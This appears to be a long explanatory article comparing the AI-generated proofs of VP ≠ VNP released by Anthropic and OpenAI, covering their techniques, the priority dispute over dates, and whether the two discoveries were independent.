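If Anthropic's case split depends on the Flat hypothesis, as seems likely from Fortnow's and Zhou's descriptions, the remaining case is that Euclidean prices do not exist. Strassen's theorem makes this case useful too, because without the prices that would forbid certain conversions, those conversions are possible and can provide unexpectedly short computations. This would fit Aaronson's description of a "compression" or "shortening" step before the diagonalization.

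Diagonalization means constructing an object that differs from everything on a list. For example, the list might contain the strings 0110, 1010, 0011 and 1101. The first bit of the first string, the second bit of the second, and so on form the string 0011. Flipping every bit gives 1100, which differs from the first string in its first bit, from the second in its second bit, and so on, so it is not on the list.

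For circuits, the list contains every polynomial that those of size s can compute. Over an infinite field there are infinitely many such circuits, because they can use any constants, so the count is of dimensions instead. A circuit with 1,000 steps uses at most 2,000 constants. A polynomial in 20 variables in which no variable is squared has 2²⁰, or about a million, coefficients. Two thousand adjustable numbers cannot produce every combination of a million coefficients, so some polynomials must be missing from the list.

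The usual way to combine diagonalization with compression is a proof by contradiction. Suppose the permanent had small circuits. Since the permanent is complete for VNP, exponential sums would then have small circuits too, and one could use them to describe a polynomial that no circuit of size s computes. This description would give the polynomial a circuit of some moderate size S. If compression could shorten any circuit of size S to size s, a circuit of size s would compute the polynomial, which is a contradiction. So if such compression were possible, the permanent would have no small circuits.

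Fortnow and Aaronson name the steps without explaining them, so Anthropic's construction may differ from this pattern. A two-case proof is appealing because it works without knowing which case is true. The lower bound follows from the prices if they exist and from their absence if they don't.

OpenAI has since proved that the Euclidean prices always exist. If the Flat hypothesis separates the cases, the second case never occurs, and the rank argument is enough on its own. Zhou's derivation indeed has no separate diagonalization step.

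### OpenAI's proof and border circuits

Less is known about the steps of OpenAI's original proof. After a first look, Aaronson described it in the same words as Anthropic's, as having a "highly nontrivial" compression and a diagonalization at the end. Zhou adds that it uses spectral prices and graph state sums. Neither says what the proof compresses or whether it has two cases.

OpenAI's follow-up papers do contain a dichotomy of this kind. Roughly, Zhou says that a field "admits ports" if there are sparse graphs of unlimited size whose edges control the distances between all pairs of points in every space of prices over that field. If a field does not admit ports, there are explicit tensors whose circuits must be about as large as the known upper bounds allow. If a field of characteristic 0 does admit ports, there is an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in time $2^{O(n^{1-\varepsilon})}$ for some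 ε > 0, which is much faster than the algorithms that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October. Much as in Anthropic's proof, one case gives strong lower bounds and the other gives short computations.

Both companies' bounds for border circuits are stronger results than those for exact circuits, because approximating a polynomial can be cheaper than computing it. For example, one cannot write 3x²y as a combination of two cubes, but

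$$\frac{(x+\varepsilon y)^3-x^3}{\varepsilon}$$

comes as close to it as one likes when ε is small. For x = 2 and y = 3, the exact value is 36. The formula gives about 36.54 for ε = 0.01 and 36.05 for ε = 0.001.

Aaronson and 凤凰网 do not explain how OpenAI obtained the border bound, but there are general reasons why both parts of such a proof should extend to approximation. Dario Bini showed in 1980 how to turn approximate bilinear algorithms into exact ones. To get an exact result for N copies of a tensor from an approximate formula, you can evaluate the formula at several values of ε and combine the results so that the errors cancel. The number of values grows only in proportion to N. If it is 10N + 1, then 1,000 copies need 10,001 values, which increases the computation per copy by less than 1 per cent. This increase shrinks towards zero as N grows, so the spectral points are the same for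 approximate and exact conversions.

The counting argument behind diagonalization also works for approximation. The polynomials approximable in s steps are limits of those computable in s steps, and adding these limits to the set does not raise its dimension, so two thousand constants are still too few to produce every combination of a million coefficients.

### Natural proofs

In the 1990s Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich explained why many attempts to prove strong lower bounds for Boolean circuits had failed. They observed that most attempts relied on a property that separates hard functions from easy ones. They called such a proof natural if no function with small circuits has the property, a large share of all functions have it, and one can check it in reasonable time from a complete table of the function's values.

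If secure pseudorandom functions exist, no natural property can work against general circuits. Pseudorandom functions have small circuits but look random to any efficient test. A natural property would be an efficient test that breaks them, because random functions would often have it and pseudorandom ones never would. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not remove this barrier, which assumes only that attacks require time $2^{n^{\varepsilon}}$ for some ε > 0. The new algorithm for sparse formulas takes time $2^{O(n/\sqrt{\log n})}$, which is much longer than $2^{n^{\varepsilon}}$ for any ε below 1.

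Aaronson thinks that diagonalization "should let these arguments evade" the barrier. A diagonal argument constructs one particular function that disagrees with every small circuit, rather than relying on a property that most functions share. A random function has almost no chance of being that function, so the proof doesn't provide a test for randomness.

The rank argument is harder to reconcile with the barrier. A random matrix usually has full rank, and rank is easy to compute, so ordinary rank arguments are typical natural proofs. Zhou's derivation relies on spectral points alone, so we can't explain it, as we could a two-case proof, by saying that the rank argument covers only some of the possibilities. One possible explanation is that the values spectral points give are hard to compute. Zhou lists as an open problem whether the asymptotic rank of a tensor, which is the largest value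 any spectral point gives it, can be approximated efficiently. If it can't, a method based on these values might fail the condition that the property be easy to check. Another possibility is that the barrier does not apply, because its algebraic version depends on an unproved assumption about how well small arithmetic circuits can imitate random polynomials.

A second barrier, relativization, often blocks diagonalization. It applies to proofs that would still work if all computers could get instant answers from some outside source. Such proofs cannot settle P versus NP, because some sources make the two classes equal and others make them different. Aaronson expects there is a reason the new proofs avoid an algebraic version of this barrier, but says he doesn't know it yet.

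These methods do not carry over easily to P versus NP. The rank argument depends on splitting a polynomial into pieces by degree, but Boolean circuits work with 0s and 1s, where X² equals X. As Zhou points out, $X_1^2X_2$ and $X_1X_2$ then describe the same function although they have different degrees, so the split no longer makes sense. The gains for Boolean circuits have been modest so far. Zhou credits Daniel Weis with using OpenAI's follow-up work to show that some problems in P need slightly more than a linear number of gates. According to 张, the Oxford researcher Varun Kanade said that P versus NP will need new mathematical methods.

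### Why neither proof uses Geometric Complexity Theory

The new proofs don't depend on the symmetries that Geometric Complexity Theory uses, because they first prove hardness for state sums and only then use completeness to extend the result to the permanent. Any other complete polynomial would work equally well in this last step, so the Hamilton cycle polynomial can replace the permanent in characteristic 2. Aaronson calls this approach "a more direct route".

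The proofs still answer the programme's original question. If the n × n permanent is the determinant of an m × m matrix, one can compute the permanent in about m⁴ steps. Anthropic's bound on circuits therefore forces m to be at least $2^{c(\log n)^{4/3}}$, where c is a quarter of the constant in the circuit bound. The border bounds imply the same for determinants that only approximate the permanent, which is what the programme sought to prove. The programme's idea that representation theory can explain the difference between the permanent and the determinant remains unproved. Fortnow, on Computational Complexity, would not predict what the result means for the programme's future.

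### Comparing the proofs step by step

Accounts differ on how similar the proofs are. Aaronson thought the techniques "look similar". 凤凰网 describes two routes that differ in method, length and bounds. 张 says the proofs share some ideas but differ at key points. The table combines what Fortnow, Aaronson and Zhou report about each step.

| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Hard polynomials | State sums on expander graphs | State sums |
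| Way of measuring hardness | Prices from a variant of Strassen's spectrum | Spectral prices |
| Case split | Two cases, probably depending on the Flat hypothesis | None mentioned |
| Compression | Yes | Yes |
| Diagonalization | In one of the two cases | At the end |
| Exponent of log n in the bound | 4/3 | 5/4 |
| Border circuits | Covered | Covered |

The first two rows are the best evidence that the proofs are alike. Many results in complexity theory use diagonalization, so its use in both papers is weak evidence of similarity. Combining state sums with spectral prices is much more specific. Researchers had mostly used Strassen's spectrum to study rank and matrix multiplication, and Aaronson, Fortnow and Zhou mention no earlier attempt to prove Valiant's conjecture with it. Zhou also studied the papers for longer than Aaronson, who wrote within about a day of their release. The next section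 discusses how both companies came to use the same tools.

The evidence that the proofs use different methods is weaker. Neither 凤凰网 nor 张 names a step where the methods diverge, and proofs that use the same method can still differ in length and in the strength of their bounds. The calculations are not identical, though, because the exponents would match if both papers had used the same graphs, label lengths and estimates.

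The case split could be a more important difference. If OpenAI's proof handles all fields with a single argument, the two papers use the same tools but differ in logical structure, and 张's description fits best. If OpenAI's proof also has two cases, the papers follow the same plan and differ mainly in their estimates.

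## Who was first

Anthropic published its proof a few hours before OpenAI. OpenAI says it had found its own proof by 6 November, 17 days before either release. Both statements can be true, so the priority dispute is mainly about whether a result counts while only the company that found it can see it.

### What the companies have said about dates

OpenAI gives the 6 November date in its repository's update log. 凤凰网, paraphrasing the entry in Chinese, writes that OpenAI "obtained" (得到) the result that day and notes that OpenAI offered no evidence. According to 凤凰网's paraphrase of the README, OpenAI leaves the question of who came first entirely to the mathematical community.

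"Obtained" could mean that the model had found the main idea, written out a full proof, or produced a proof that Lean accepted. The difference matters because a proof that looks finished may still need work. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted three withdrawn proofs and 14 repaired ones four days after OpenAI's October release. Mathematicians usually date a theorem from the first complete proof. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993, but it had a gap, which he and Richard Taylor closed in September 1994. Accounts normally date the proof to 1994 or 1995. If OpenAI's model had only an outline or a flawed draft on 6 November, the relevant date would be later.

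Accounts of Anthropic's release don't give the date Claude found its proof, and Faisal gives only the date of posting. Claude may well have found it earlier, as with the Riemann proof, which Alpöge and Claude finished four days before Alpöge announced it. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, quotes Alpöge's explanation that the timing was "subject to a constraint to respect", which Alpöge had discussed with Anthropic's leadership.

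Claude's paper lists an OpenAI manuscript in its bibliography. If that manuscript comes from the October release, Claude finished the paper after 6 October. The proof itself could be older, because an author can add a reference at the last moment.

### The case for the posting date

Judging who was first by publication date applies the same rule to everyone, and anyone can check the date. To accept a company's claim to an earlier date, outsiders have to trust records that the company controls. Publication also makes a proof useful to others. Mathematicians could compile Anthropic's Lean code, look for mistakes and build on the argument only after it was published on the afternoon of 23 November.

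Deciding priority by posting date also gives companies a reason to share their results. If the date of discovery decided it, a company could keep a theorem to itself for months, wait for a competitor to publish and then claim to have been first. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), an independent group of nine researchers at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, does not propose a rule for priority. But using the posting date fits the first principle in its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), that AI labs should release significant results as soon as possible. AGMAI based its recommendations on more than 600 replies from the mathematical community.

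OpenAI's earlier announcements show why mathematicians might be wary of unpublished results. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, reports that OpenAI announced on a press call in September that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, while the mathematicians it was in dispute with had published Lean proofs. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* announced that the same model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems. The proofs came out on 6 October. Such an announcement cannot establish priority for a theorem it does not name. For VP ≠ VNP there was not even an announcement, as 凤凰网 mentions no public sign of the 6 November result before Anthropic's release.

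People already tend to judge who was first by posting dates. According to 凤凰网, everyone looked first at the merge times of the two repositories.

In mathematics, however, a few hours rarely matter. Mathematicians usually establish a date by posting a preprint, a version of a paper that has not yet been peer reviewed. The main preprint server for mathematics records when each paper arrived, but it announces new papers in daily batches, with a cutoff at 2 p.m. Eastern time. Anthropic's merge came at 4:43 p.m. Eastern time and OpenAI's at 8:30 p.m. If the companies had submitted their papers to the server at those times, both would have appeared in the same batch the following evening.

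GitHub is also a weaker record than a preprint server, because the owner of a repository can rename files, delete branches and rewrite the commit history. AGMAI recommends repositories that no AI lab controls and that give each paper a permanent identifier and record later changes. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* said in October that the company was looking at community-hosted alternatives, but in November both companies still used their own repositories.

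A strict posting rule can also make people rush. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had been working on the same hypothesis without AI. According to Torres, this was a year earlier than planned, and readers using AI models reported problems in it within about eight hours. Willison quotes a comment in which the mathematician Terence Tao warned that a mere rumour about someone's project can now set off a huge AI effort to solve the problem first, and that researchers may respond by "no longer sharing any promising research directions".

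These harms mostly affect people who work slowly and talk about unfinished work. They are a reason not to make too much of small differences in posting dates, but they do not strengthen the claim of a company that told nobody about its result.

### The case for the date of discovery

If priority means being the first to establish a result, it belongs to whoever first had a complete and correct proof, even if no one else knew about it until it was published.

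A company may have good reasons to wait before publishing, such as finishing the Lean check, making the paper readable or looking for earlier work that it ought to cite. AGMAI asks labs to do all of this themselves instead of leaving it to mathematicians. Judging priority by posting date alone would penalise a company that followed this advice while a less careful competitor posted a draft first. Release dates can also depend on non-mathematical matters, as the constraint on Alpöge's announcement shows.

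A delay of 17 days would not be unusual for OpenAI, which announced its more than 100 results on 21 September and released the proofs 15 days later, after consulting AGMAI. This makes the statement about 6 November plausible but does not prove it.

Historians take unpublished work into account when the documents are good enough. Gottfried Leibniz published calculus first, in 1684, but Isaac Newton's manuscripts show that he had developed it before Leibniz, in the 1660s. Historians now credit both men with discovering it independently.

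A closer parallel comes from cryptography. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, found a method of encryption in which the key for locking a message can be public. GCHQ kept it secret until 1997. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman discovered the method independently in 1977 and published it. Hardly anyone disputes that Cocks was first, but the other three are still credited with their discovery, and the method is still called RSA after them.

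If mathematicians treated OpenAI the way GCHQ was treated, a confirmed date of 6 November would earn it recognition for an earlier discovery, but Anthropic would still have published first. OpenAI's case is somewhat better in one respect, since it waited 17 days, while GCHQ waited 24 years.

Even if OpenAI's statement is accurate, OpenAI discovered its proof first only if Claude found its own after 6 November. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether it did, so the date of discovery does not yet favour either company.

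### The case for joint credit

Mathematicians often give joint credit when people prove the same theorem independently at about the same time. A well-known example from complexity theory is the Immerman–Szelepcsényi theorem, which Neil Immerman and Róbert Szelepcsényi each proved independently in 1987. A computer that can guess but has limited memory can easily confirm that a path connects two points in a network, by guessing the path one step at a time. They showed that it can also confirm that no path exists, using about the same amount of memory.

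This had seemed much harder, because the computer has to rule out every possible path without storing which points it has visited. Both proofs rely on counting. Given the number of points reachable in k steps, the computer can guess these points one after another, check each guess and use the total to make sure it has missed none. It can then work out the number reachable in k + 1 steps, and so on until it has covered the whole network.

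Immerman worked in the United States and Szelepcsényi was a student in Czechoslovakia. Szelepcsényi's proof appeared in a bulletin in 1987 and Immerman's in a journal in 1988. Both are credited with the theorem despite the different dates. It is named after both of them, and in 1995 they shared the Gödel Prize, a major award in theoretical computer science.

The four-hour gap between the two proofs need not prevent joint credit, since even results published years apart have shared it. In 1971, Stephen Cook published the theorem that launched the study of NP-completeness. Leonid Levin, working separately in the Soviet Union, published a version in 1973, and most textbooks now call the result the Cook–Levin theorem.

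These precedents apply only if the two proofs were independent, which the next section examines. For joint credit, OpenAI would only need to show that it had the proof before it could have seen Anthropic's, whether that was on 6 November or as late as the morning of 23 November.

Complexity theorists seem to be moving towards joint credit. Gasarch's post on Computational Complexity credits both companies, and Aaronson (2026) refers to "OpenAI's and Anthropic's proofs" in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*. Neither discusses the 6 November date. Fortnow's post on the same blog leaves out OpenAI, although it appeared about 17 hours after OpenAI's merge. The post doesn't discuss priority, so the omission is hardly a judgment against OpenAI.

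Anthropic and OpenAI could share credit for separating VP from VNP and still be credited separately for stronger results. Based on what the companies have published, the bound with exponent 4/3 is Anthropic's, and the larger bound of 24 November is OpenAI's.

### Credit to people and to models

One can also argue that it matters little which of the two machine-made proofs came first. Priority helps mathematicians get jobs, grants and prizes, and it rewards them for spending years on problems they may never solve, but a model doesn't need these incentives. The companies gain mainly publicity from being first, and AGMAI asks them not to use mathematical results to market their models.

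Palazzolo recalls in *OpenAI Is Close To Solving Another Millennium Prize Math Problem* that mathematicians in the Navier–Stokes dispute accused OpenAI of trying to steal their thunder. Those mathematicians had their own work at stake. For VP ≠ VNP, by contrast, the known rivals are two companies, and no outside researcher has come forward with a competing proof.

Many people have a claim to credit for the ideas behind the proofs, above all Valiant for completeness and Strassen for the asymptotic spectrum. AGMAI recommends that labs cite the papers that introduced an idea, even if the model rediscovered it without having seen them. Claude's long bibliography is a good start, but a long bibliography can still fail to match each idea with the right source.

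Explanation also deserves credit, such as Zhou's account of the two proofs. Such work has often counted for less in mathematics than proving a theorem first, but that makes less sense once models can produce proofs faster than people can read them. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), from a meeting of 32 mathematicians in October, says that the relative merits of different kinds of scholarly work are changing rapidly and that academic incentives must change too. It also recommends expanding publication formats to make room for exposition. AGMAI says labs should help pay for the work of understanding their results. OpenAI promised in October to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes.

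It is less clear what credit the models should get, and whether Anthropic was right to list Claude as an author. AGMAI describes a traditional standard under which an author should understand the argument, have checked it personally and take full responsibility for it. Claude cannot answer for an error in the way a human author can, and no human at either company has publicly taken on that role for its proof. But listing Claude as the author tells readers where the proof came from, which a list of Anthropic employees would not.

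Institutions have not settled this either. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, has yet to decide who, if anyone, will receive the prize for the proof by Alpöge and Claude. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules predate AI, as AIAIAI.FYI's *Math* reports. Valiant's conjecture is not on the institute's list of prize problems, so no committee is obliged to decide who proved it first. OpenAI leaves priority to the mathematical community, which in effect means leaving it to the habits of authors, teachers and prize juries over many years.

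The order in which the two companies released their proofs is a poor guide to who deserves thanks for the theorem. The historical record should still have the dates right, and even people who don't care which company gets the credit may want to know when each model could do the work.

### What OpenAI's file names show

OpenAI puts a date in each paper's folder name. Links in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) and in Aaronson's posts let readers compare some of these dates with the release dates, given here in US time.

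| Paper | Date in the folder name | Release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique Games Conjecture | 23 September | 6 October | 13 days |
| L = BPL (randomness and small memory) | 23 September | 6 October | 13 days |
| Matrix multiplication, exponent at most 9/4 | 2 October | 6 October | 4 days |
| VP ≠ VNP | 23 November | 23 November | none |
| Matrix multiplication, exponent exactly 9/4 | 24 November | 24 November | none |

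The October dates may be the days on which OpenAI finished the manuscripts. They cannot be release dates, so OpenAI sometimes keeps a dated paper for about two weeks before releasing it. If OpenAI also dated the VP ≠ VNP paper by when it finished the manuscript, it finished and released that paper on the same day.

The date in the folder name is compatible with a discovery on 6 November followed by 17 days of writing, checking and formalizing. It fits less well with a paper that was already complete on 6 November, which would probably have an earlier date in the name. OpenAI may also have switched to using release dates. Because OpenAI chose the folder name, it would have been weak evidence even if it had read "November 6".

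The nine papers that OpenAI posted on 24 November also suggest, indirectly, that it had the main ideas somewhat before 23 November. Some build on the same tools as the VP ≠ VNP proof, and miho reports that the main theorems of the two most prominent ones also came with Lean proofs. It seems unlikely that OpenAI started all this work only after releasing the VP ≠ VNP proof the evening before. However, according to OpenAI, the average result in its October release needed computation equivalent to only about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, so a model might do such work within days. The papers therefore don't show whether OpenAI had the main ideas by 6 November or only by, say, 18 November.

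### What could confirm an unpublished date

The best evidence would be a cryptographic commitment, which lets someone prove later that a file existed on a certain date without revealing it at the time. The owner uses a program such as SHA-256 to turn the file into a 64-character code, called a hash, and publishes the hash somewhere outside their control, like a newspaper. When the owner later reveals the file, anyone can run the same program on it and compare the hashes. A match is strong evidence because nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash.

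What a published hash can prove depends on what the file contains. A company could publish one hash for the sentence "VP = VNP" and another for "VP ≠ VNP", then reveal whichever turned out to be true. That trick does not work with a complete Lean proof. If OpenAI had published the hash of its Lean code on 6 November, anyone could now compile the code and confirm that a correct proof existed on that day. Newton made a primitive commitment in a 1676 letter meant for Leibniz, where he hid a sentence about his method by listing only the letters it contained. The list established that he had known the sentence, but not how much of the method he had worked out.

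No account of the release mentions either company publishing a hash of its proof beforehand. Publishing one now would not show who was first, because a hash published in December proves only that the file existed by then.

An outside witness could also confirm the date. The French Academy of Sciences has long accepted sealed envelopes for this purpose. In February 1940 Wolfgang Doeblin, a mathematician serving in the French army, sent it one about random processes. The academy opened the envelope in 2000, and its contents showed that Doeblin had anticipated important parts of Kiyosi Itô's later work. A dated email from a mathematician who had read OpenAI's proof before Anthropic's release could serve the same purpose. Early readers are common in mathematics. Brian Conrad, for example, had been reading Masullo's draft for months before Vakil posted it.

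AGMAI might be able to provide witnesses in future, since its members take no payment and it is independent of any AI company. OpenAI consulted it about the October results, but neither AGMAI nor OpenAI has said that any member saw the VP ≠ VNP proof early.

Failing that, the companies could release logs. AGMAI already recommends publishing the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning and the time taken, and encourages labs to add the original outputs. Leech and colleagues point out that in October OpenAI published prompts and summaries for only ten results, and neither company has released such records for VP ≠ VNP. Full logs would show whether the model had an idea, a draft or a finished proof on 6 November. They are also hard to forge, because the records of the model's run, the drafts and the Lean checks would all have to agree.

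Logs are still weaker evidence than a commitment, because the company controls them and can choose which ones to show. Dates in a code project's version history need particular care, since whoever saves a change can set them to any value. A record of when the files first reached another company's server would be better evidence. Whoever examines the logs must also be independent. The Royal Society investigated the dispute between Newton and Leibniz in 1712 and decided in Newton's favor, but Newton was its president and had secretly written much of the report.

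To settle who found a proof first, outsiders would need a complete proof from OpenAI that can be shown to have existed on 6 November, and the date from Anthropic on which Claude first had one.

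## What connected the two results

Anthropic and OpenAI can share credit for VP ≠ VNP, as Immerman and Szelepcsényi do for their theorem, only if neither took the proof from the other. People have reason to ask whether one did, because the rival companies published proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture on the same afternoon, using similar tools. The timing may have been chance, or Anthropic's release may have prompted OpenAI's. The models may have drawn on the same public papers, or one company may have copied the other's proof or heard about it through a leak. More than one of these may be true, since shared papers could explain the similar tools but not why the proofs appeared 3 hours 47 minutes apart.

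### The Exponential Time Hypothesis in October

Four weeks earlier, on 26 October, both companies had announced that their models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition involves three of the variables. Trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that no algorithm can do much better, meaning that for some fixed c > 0 every algorithm needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps.

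Both companies had an obvious reason to attack ETH, because many papers depend on it. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), Anthropic counted more than 800 that assume ETH or a stronger hypothesis.

Fortnow gave the order of events two days after the announcements, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). OpenAI went first, with a paper, a Lean proof and an arrangement for Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams to study the result. Anthropic released its own paper later. OpenAI's algorithm solves a 3-SAT problem with m conditions in time

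$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\;2^{\,O\left(n\,\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}.$$

The fraction that multiplies n in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually drops below cn for any fixed c > 0. If the hidden constant is 1, the exponent is about 0.13n when n is $2^{10{,}000}$ and 0.02n when n is $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$. The saving has no practical use. In *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, Voss (2026) writes that Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only above $10^{10{,}000}$ variables.

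Novaknown gives the same exponent for Anthropic's paper, including the log log n. The two bounds matched less closely in November, when their exponents were 4/3 and 5/4.

Anthropic says its model found the algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and "no human input", and Novaknown reports that OpenAI's model found one the same day. The announcements also fell on a single day, ten days later. No one has reported outside confirmation of the discovery dates. Самойлова (2026), in *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени*, a report on the Russian science site N + 1, says that the two models reached the result independently, but doesn't explain how anyone knows this.

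### Chance

Suppose each company posts its proof at a random moment in the same 30 days and takes no notice of the other. Once one proof is out, the other must appear in the 3 hours 47 minutes before or after it. That is a stretch of about 7.6 hours out of 720, so the chance is about 1%. The exact formula, which allows for the ends of the window, is

$$P = 1-\left(1-\frac{d}{T}\right)^2,$$

where d is the gap and T is the length of the window.

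| Window | Chance of a gap under 3 h 47 min | Chance of a gap under 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.0% | 6.6% |
| 90 days | 0.35% | 2.2% |
| One year | 0.09% | 0.55% |

The choice of window matters most in this calculation. The conjecture had stood since 1979, but models that could prove it were new. According to OpenAI, its model had proved it less than three weeks earlier. If both companies' models became good enough in the same autumn, a window of 30 days is more realistic than a year.

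Companies also don't post at random moments. Anthropic and OpenAI are both in California, and both merged their files on a Monday afternoon. A 30-day window has about 21 working days, so two companies that each pick one at random choose the same day 4.8% of the time. If each then picks a random time between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m., the releases fall within 3 hours 47 minutes of each other in about two thirds of those cases. This raises the overall chance from 1% to about 3%. It was also the week of Thanksgiving, and both companies could have wanted to release in the first three days, before the holiday.

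A more serious weakness is that nobody chose VP ≠ VNP, or a limit of 3 hours 47 minutes, in advance. People noticed the coincidence and then asked how unlikely it was. The same mistake makes shared birthdays look remarkable. Two particular people have a 1 in 365 chance of sharing a birthday, but a room of 23 people has about an even chance of including a pair who do.

If both companies release proofs of the same ten problems, with both proofs of each problem falling within a 30-day window, the chance that the two proofs of at least one problem come out within 3 hours 47 minutes of each other is about 10%. For 50 problems it is 41%, and for 100 it is 65%. Even with windows of a year, 100 problems give 8%. A third company raises the odds, because three companies working on one problem make three pairs instead of one, and Mowshowitz (2026) notes in the weekly newsletter *AI #196* that Google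 had also begun to publish proofs. Readers would probably have been just as struck by a gap of ten hours, or by two proofs of some other famous conjecture.

How much more plausible this makes coincidence depends on how many problems both companies have solved, which is not public. OpenAI's model had solved 372 problems by early October, according to Самойлова, but a problem counts here only if Anthropic also released a proof of it. At least three qualify: ETH, VP ≠ VNP and the lower bound on formulas for the permanent that both companies proved earlier in the year.

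Two same-day pairs out of three would be hard to attribute to luck. With 21 working days to choose from, that would happen by chance about 0.7% of the time. If the companies had twenty results in common, two or more same-day pairs would occur by chance about 25% of the time and would need no explanation. A full list of the results both have proved, with release dates, would be a good test. It would rule out chance if most pairs fell on the same day, but if most were weeks apart, the two famous ones might be a selection effect.

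Chance also does nothing to explain why both proofs combine Strassen's asymptotic spectrum with polynomials built from graphs.

### One release prompting the other

OpenAI says it had its result on 6 November, and it posted 17 days later. If its release had been equally likely to come at any moment in a 17-day period, the chance that it would fall in the 3 hours 47 minutes right after Anthropic's would have been 0.9%. If OpenAI had a finished proof and released it in response to Anthropic's, a gap of a few hours would be expected, because someone would have to notice the paper, decide to respond, and merge existing files.

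Once a competitor publishes a theorem, a company has much less reason to hold back its own proof, because each day of delay makes that proof look more like an imitation. The companies may well have more results in reserve, which would let them answer a rival's release the same day. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) describes a widespread suspicion that the published theorems are only a fraction of what the models have proved, and cites Aaronson, who is "virtually certain" that the labs are holding back at least one major result in cryptography.

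The October releases fit this pattern. By the companies' accounts, both had the refutation of ETH for ten days without publishing it. Both then published on the same day. OpenAI was first that time, so if one company's release does prompt the other's, it happens in both directions.

Relations between the companies and mathematicians had already turned competitive in September, during the dispute over the Navier–Stokes equations. Gizmodo's *The Fight Over OpenAI's Math Breakthrough* called the dispute "a new kind of scientific arms race" in its headline. Scientific American quoted Buckmaster, a mathematician in the dispute, as hoping the labs would "set the petty posturing aside".

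None of this shows that OpenAI reacted to Anthropic. How strongly the timing suggests a reaction depends on how likely one seemed beforehand. Suppose that, before the times were known, unrelated releases seemed nine times as likely as a prompted one, and that half of all prompted releases come within 3 hours 47 minutes. Using the 1% figure for unrelated releases, the odds after seeing the times are 0.5 to 9 × 0.0105, or about 5 to 1 in favour of a reaction. With the 3% figure for working hours, they fall to less than 2 to 1. The inputs are guesses, but they show why a 1% chance of coincidence does not mean a 99% chance that something else happened.

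OpenAI posted nine more papers on 24 November, and it can hardly have produced them all in response to Anthropic's release the day before. It may have planned to publish the whole group that week, in which case Anthropic's release brought the first paper forward by a day at most, if at all. Aaronson writes that both companies kept uploading files through the night of the 24th, so Anthropic may also have been preparing a batch.

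The border bound missing from OpenAI's Lean code is weak evidence of haste, because OpenAI's Lean proof for ETH also proved less than its paper. According to Novaknown, the paper has log log n in the exponent where the Lean proof has (log log n)². OpenAI released that result before Anthropic did, so it was not rushing to answer anyone.

OpenAI could refute this explanation with a calendar entry, an email to a journalist, or another record from before 1:43 p.m. Pacific time on 23 November that shows a release was planned for that afternoon.

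Even if Anthropic's proof prompted OpenAI to release its own, the discoveries would be no less independent. If OpenAI already had a complete proof when it saw Anthropic's, then Anthropic influenced only when OpenAI's was published. Prompting also does not explain the similar tools, or why both models refuted ETH on 16 October.

### Shared public sources

Anthropic's and OpenAI's models could both use the whole published literature on algebraic complexity, including each other's papers. The most relevant sources were public well before the releases, as the table shows.

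| Source | Public since | Before OpenAI's stated discovery on 6 November | Before the releases on 23 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strassen's papers on the asymptotic spectrum | 1980s | decades | decades |
| OpenAI's first large collection of manuscripts | 6 October | 31 days | 48 days |
| Both companies' papers on ETH | 26 October | 11 days | 28 days |
| Simpler refutations of ETH by Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali | 28 October at the latest | 9 days | 26 days |

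Both proofs draw on Strassen's asymptotic spectrum, which makes his work their clearest common source. According to 凤凰网, Claude's bibliography includes Strassen along with Valiant, Raz and Mulmuley. But Strassen's theory had been available for about four decades without anyone using it to prove Valiant's conjecture, so it can't explain why two proofs appeared in the same month. Something more recent, either in the literature or in the models, must explain the timing.

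OpenAI's October manuscripts are the best candidate in the literature for a link between the two proofs. The *OpenAI Math Collection* lists several on neighbouring subjects. One gives an algorithm that multiplies matrices with exponent at most 9/4, and another proves the cubic bound for the permanent versus determinant question. Others prove lower bounds for circuits with few layers or construct Ramanujan graphs, which are among the best expanders. Anthropic's proof uses expanders, but mathematicians knew how to build good ones long before October.

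The matrix multiplication result could have led both models to a similar approach. Many complexity theorists had expected the true exponent to be 2. An algorithm with an exponent of exactly 9/4 raised the question of whether a lower exponent was possible, and Strassen had developed the spectrum to answer questions of this kind. Matrix multiplication is also the simplest case of the graph polynomials in both VP ≠ VNP proofs. A model that tried to prove 9/4 optimal, and then replaced the triangle with larger graphs, would come close to the approach both companies took. Neither company has described its model doing this. However, OpenAI published a proof that 9/4 is optimal the day after its VP ≠ VNP paper, which at least shows that its model used related tools on the two problems.

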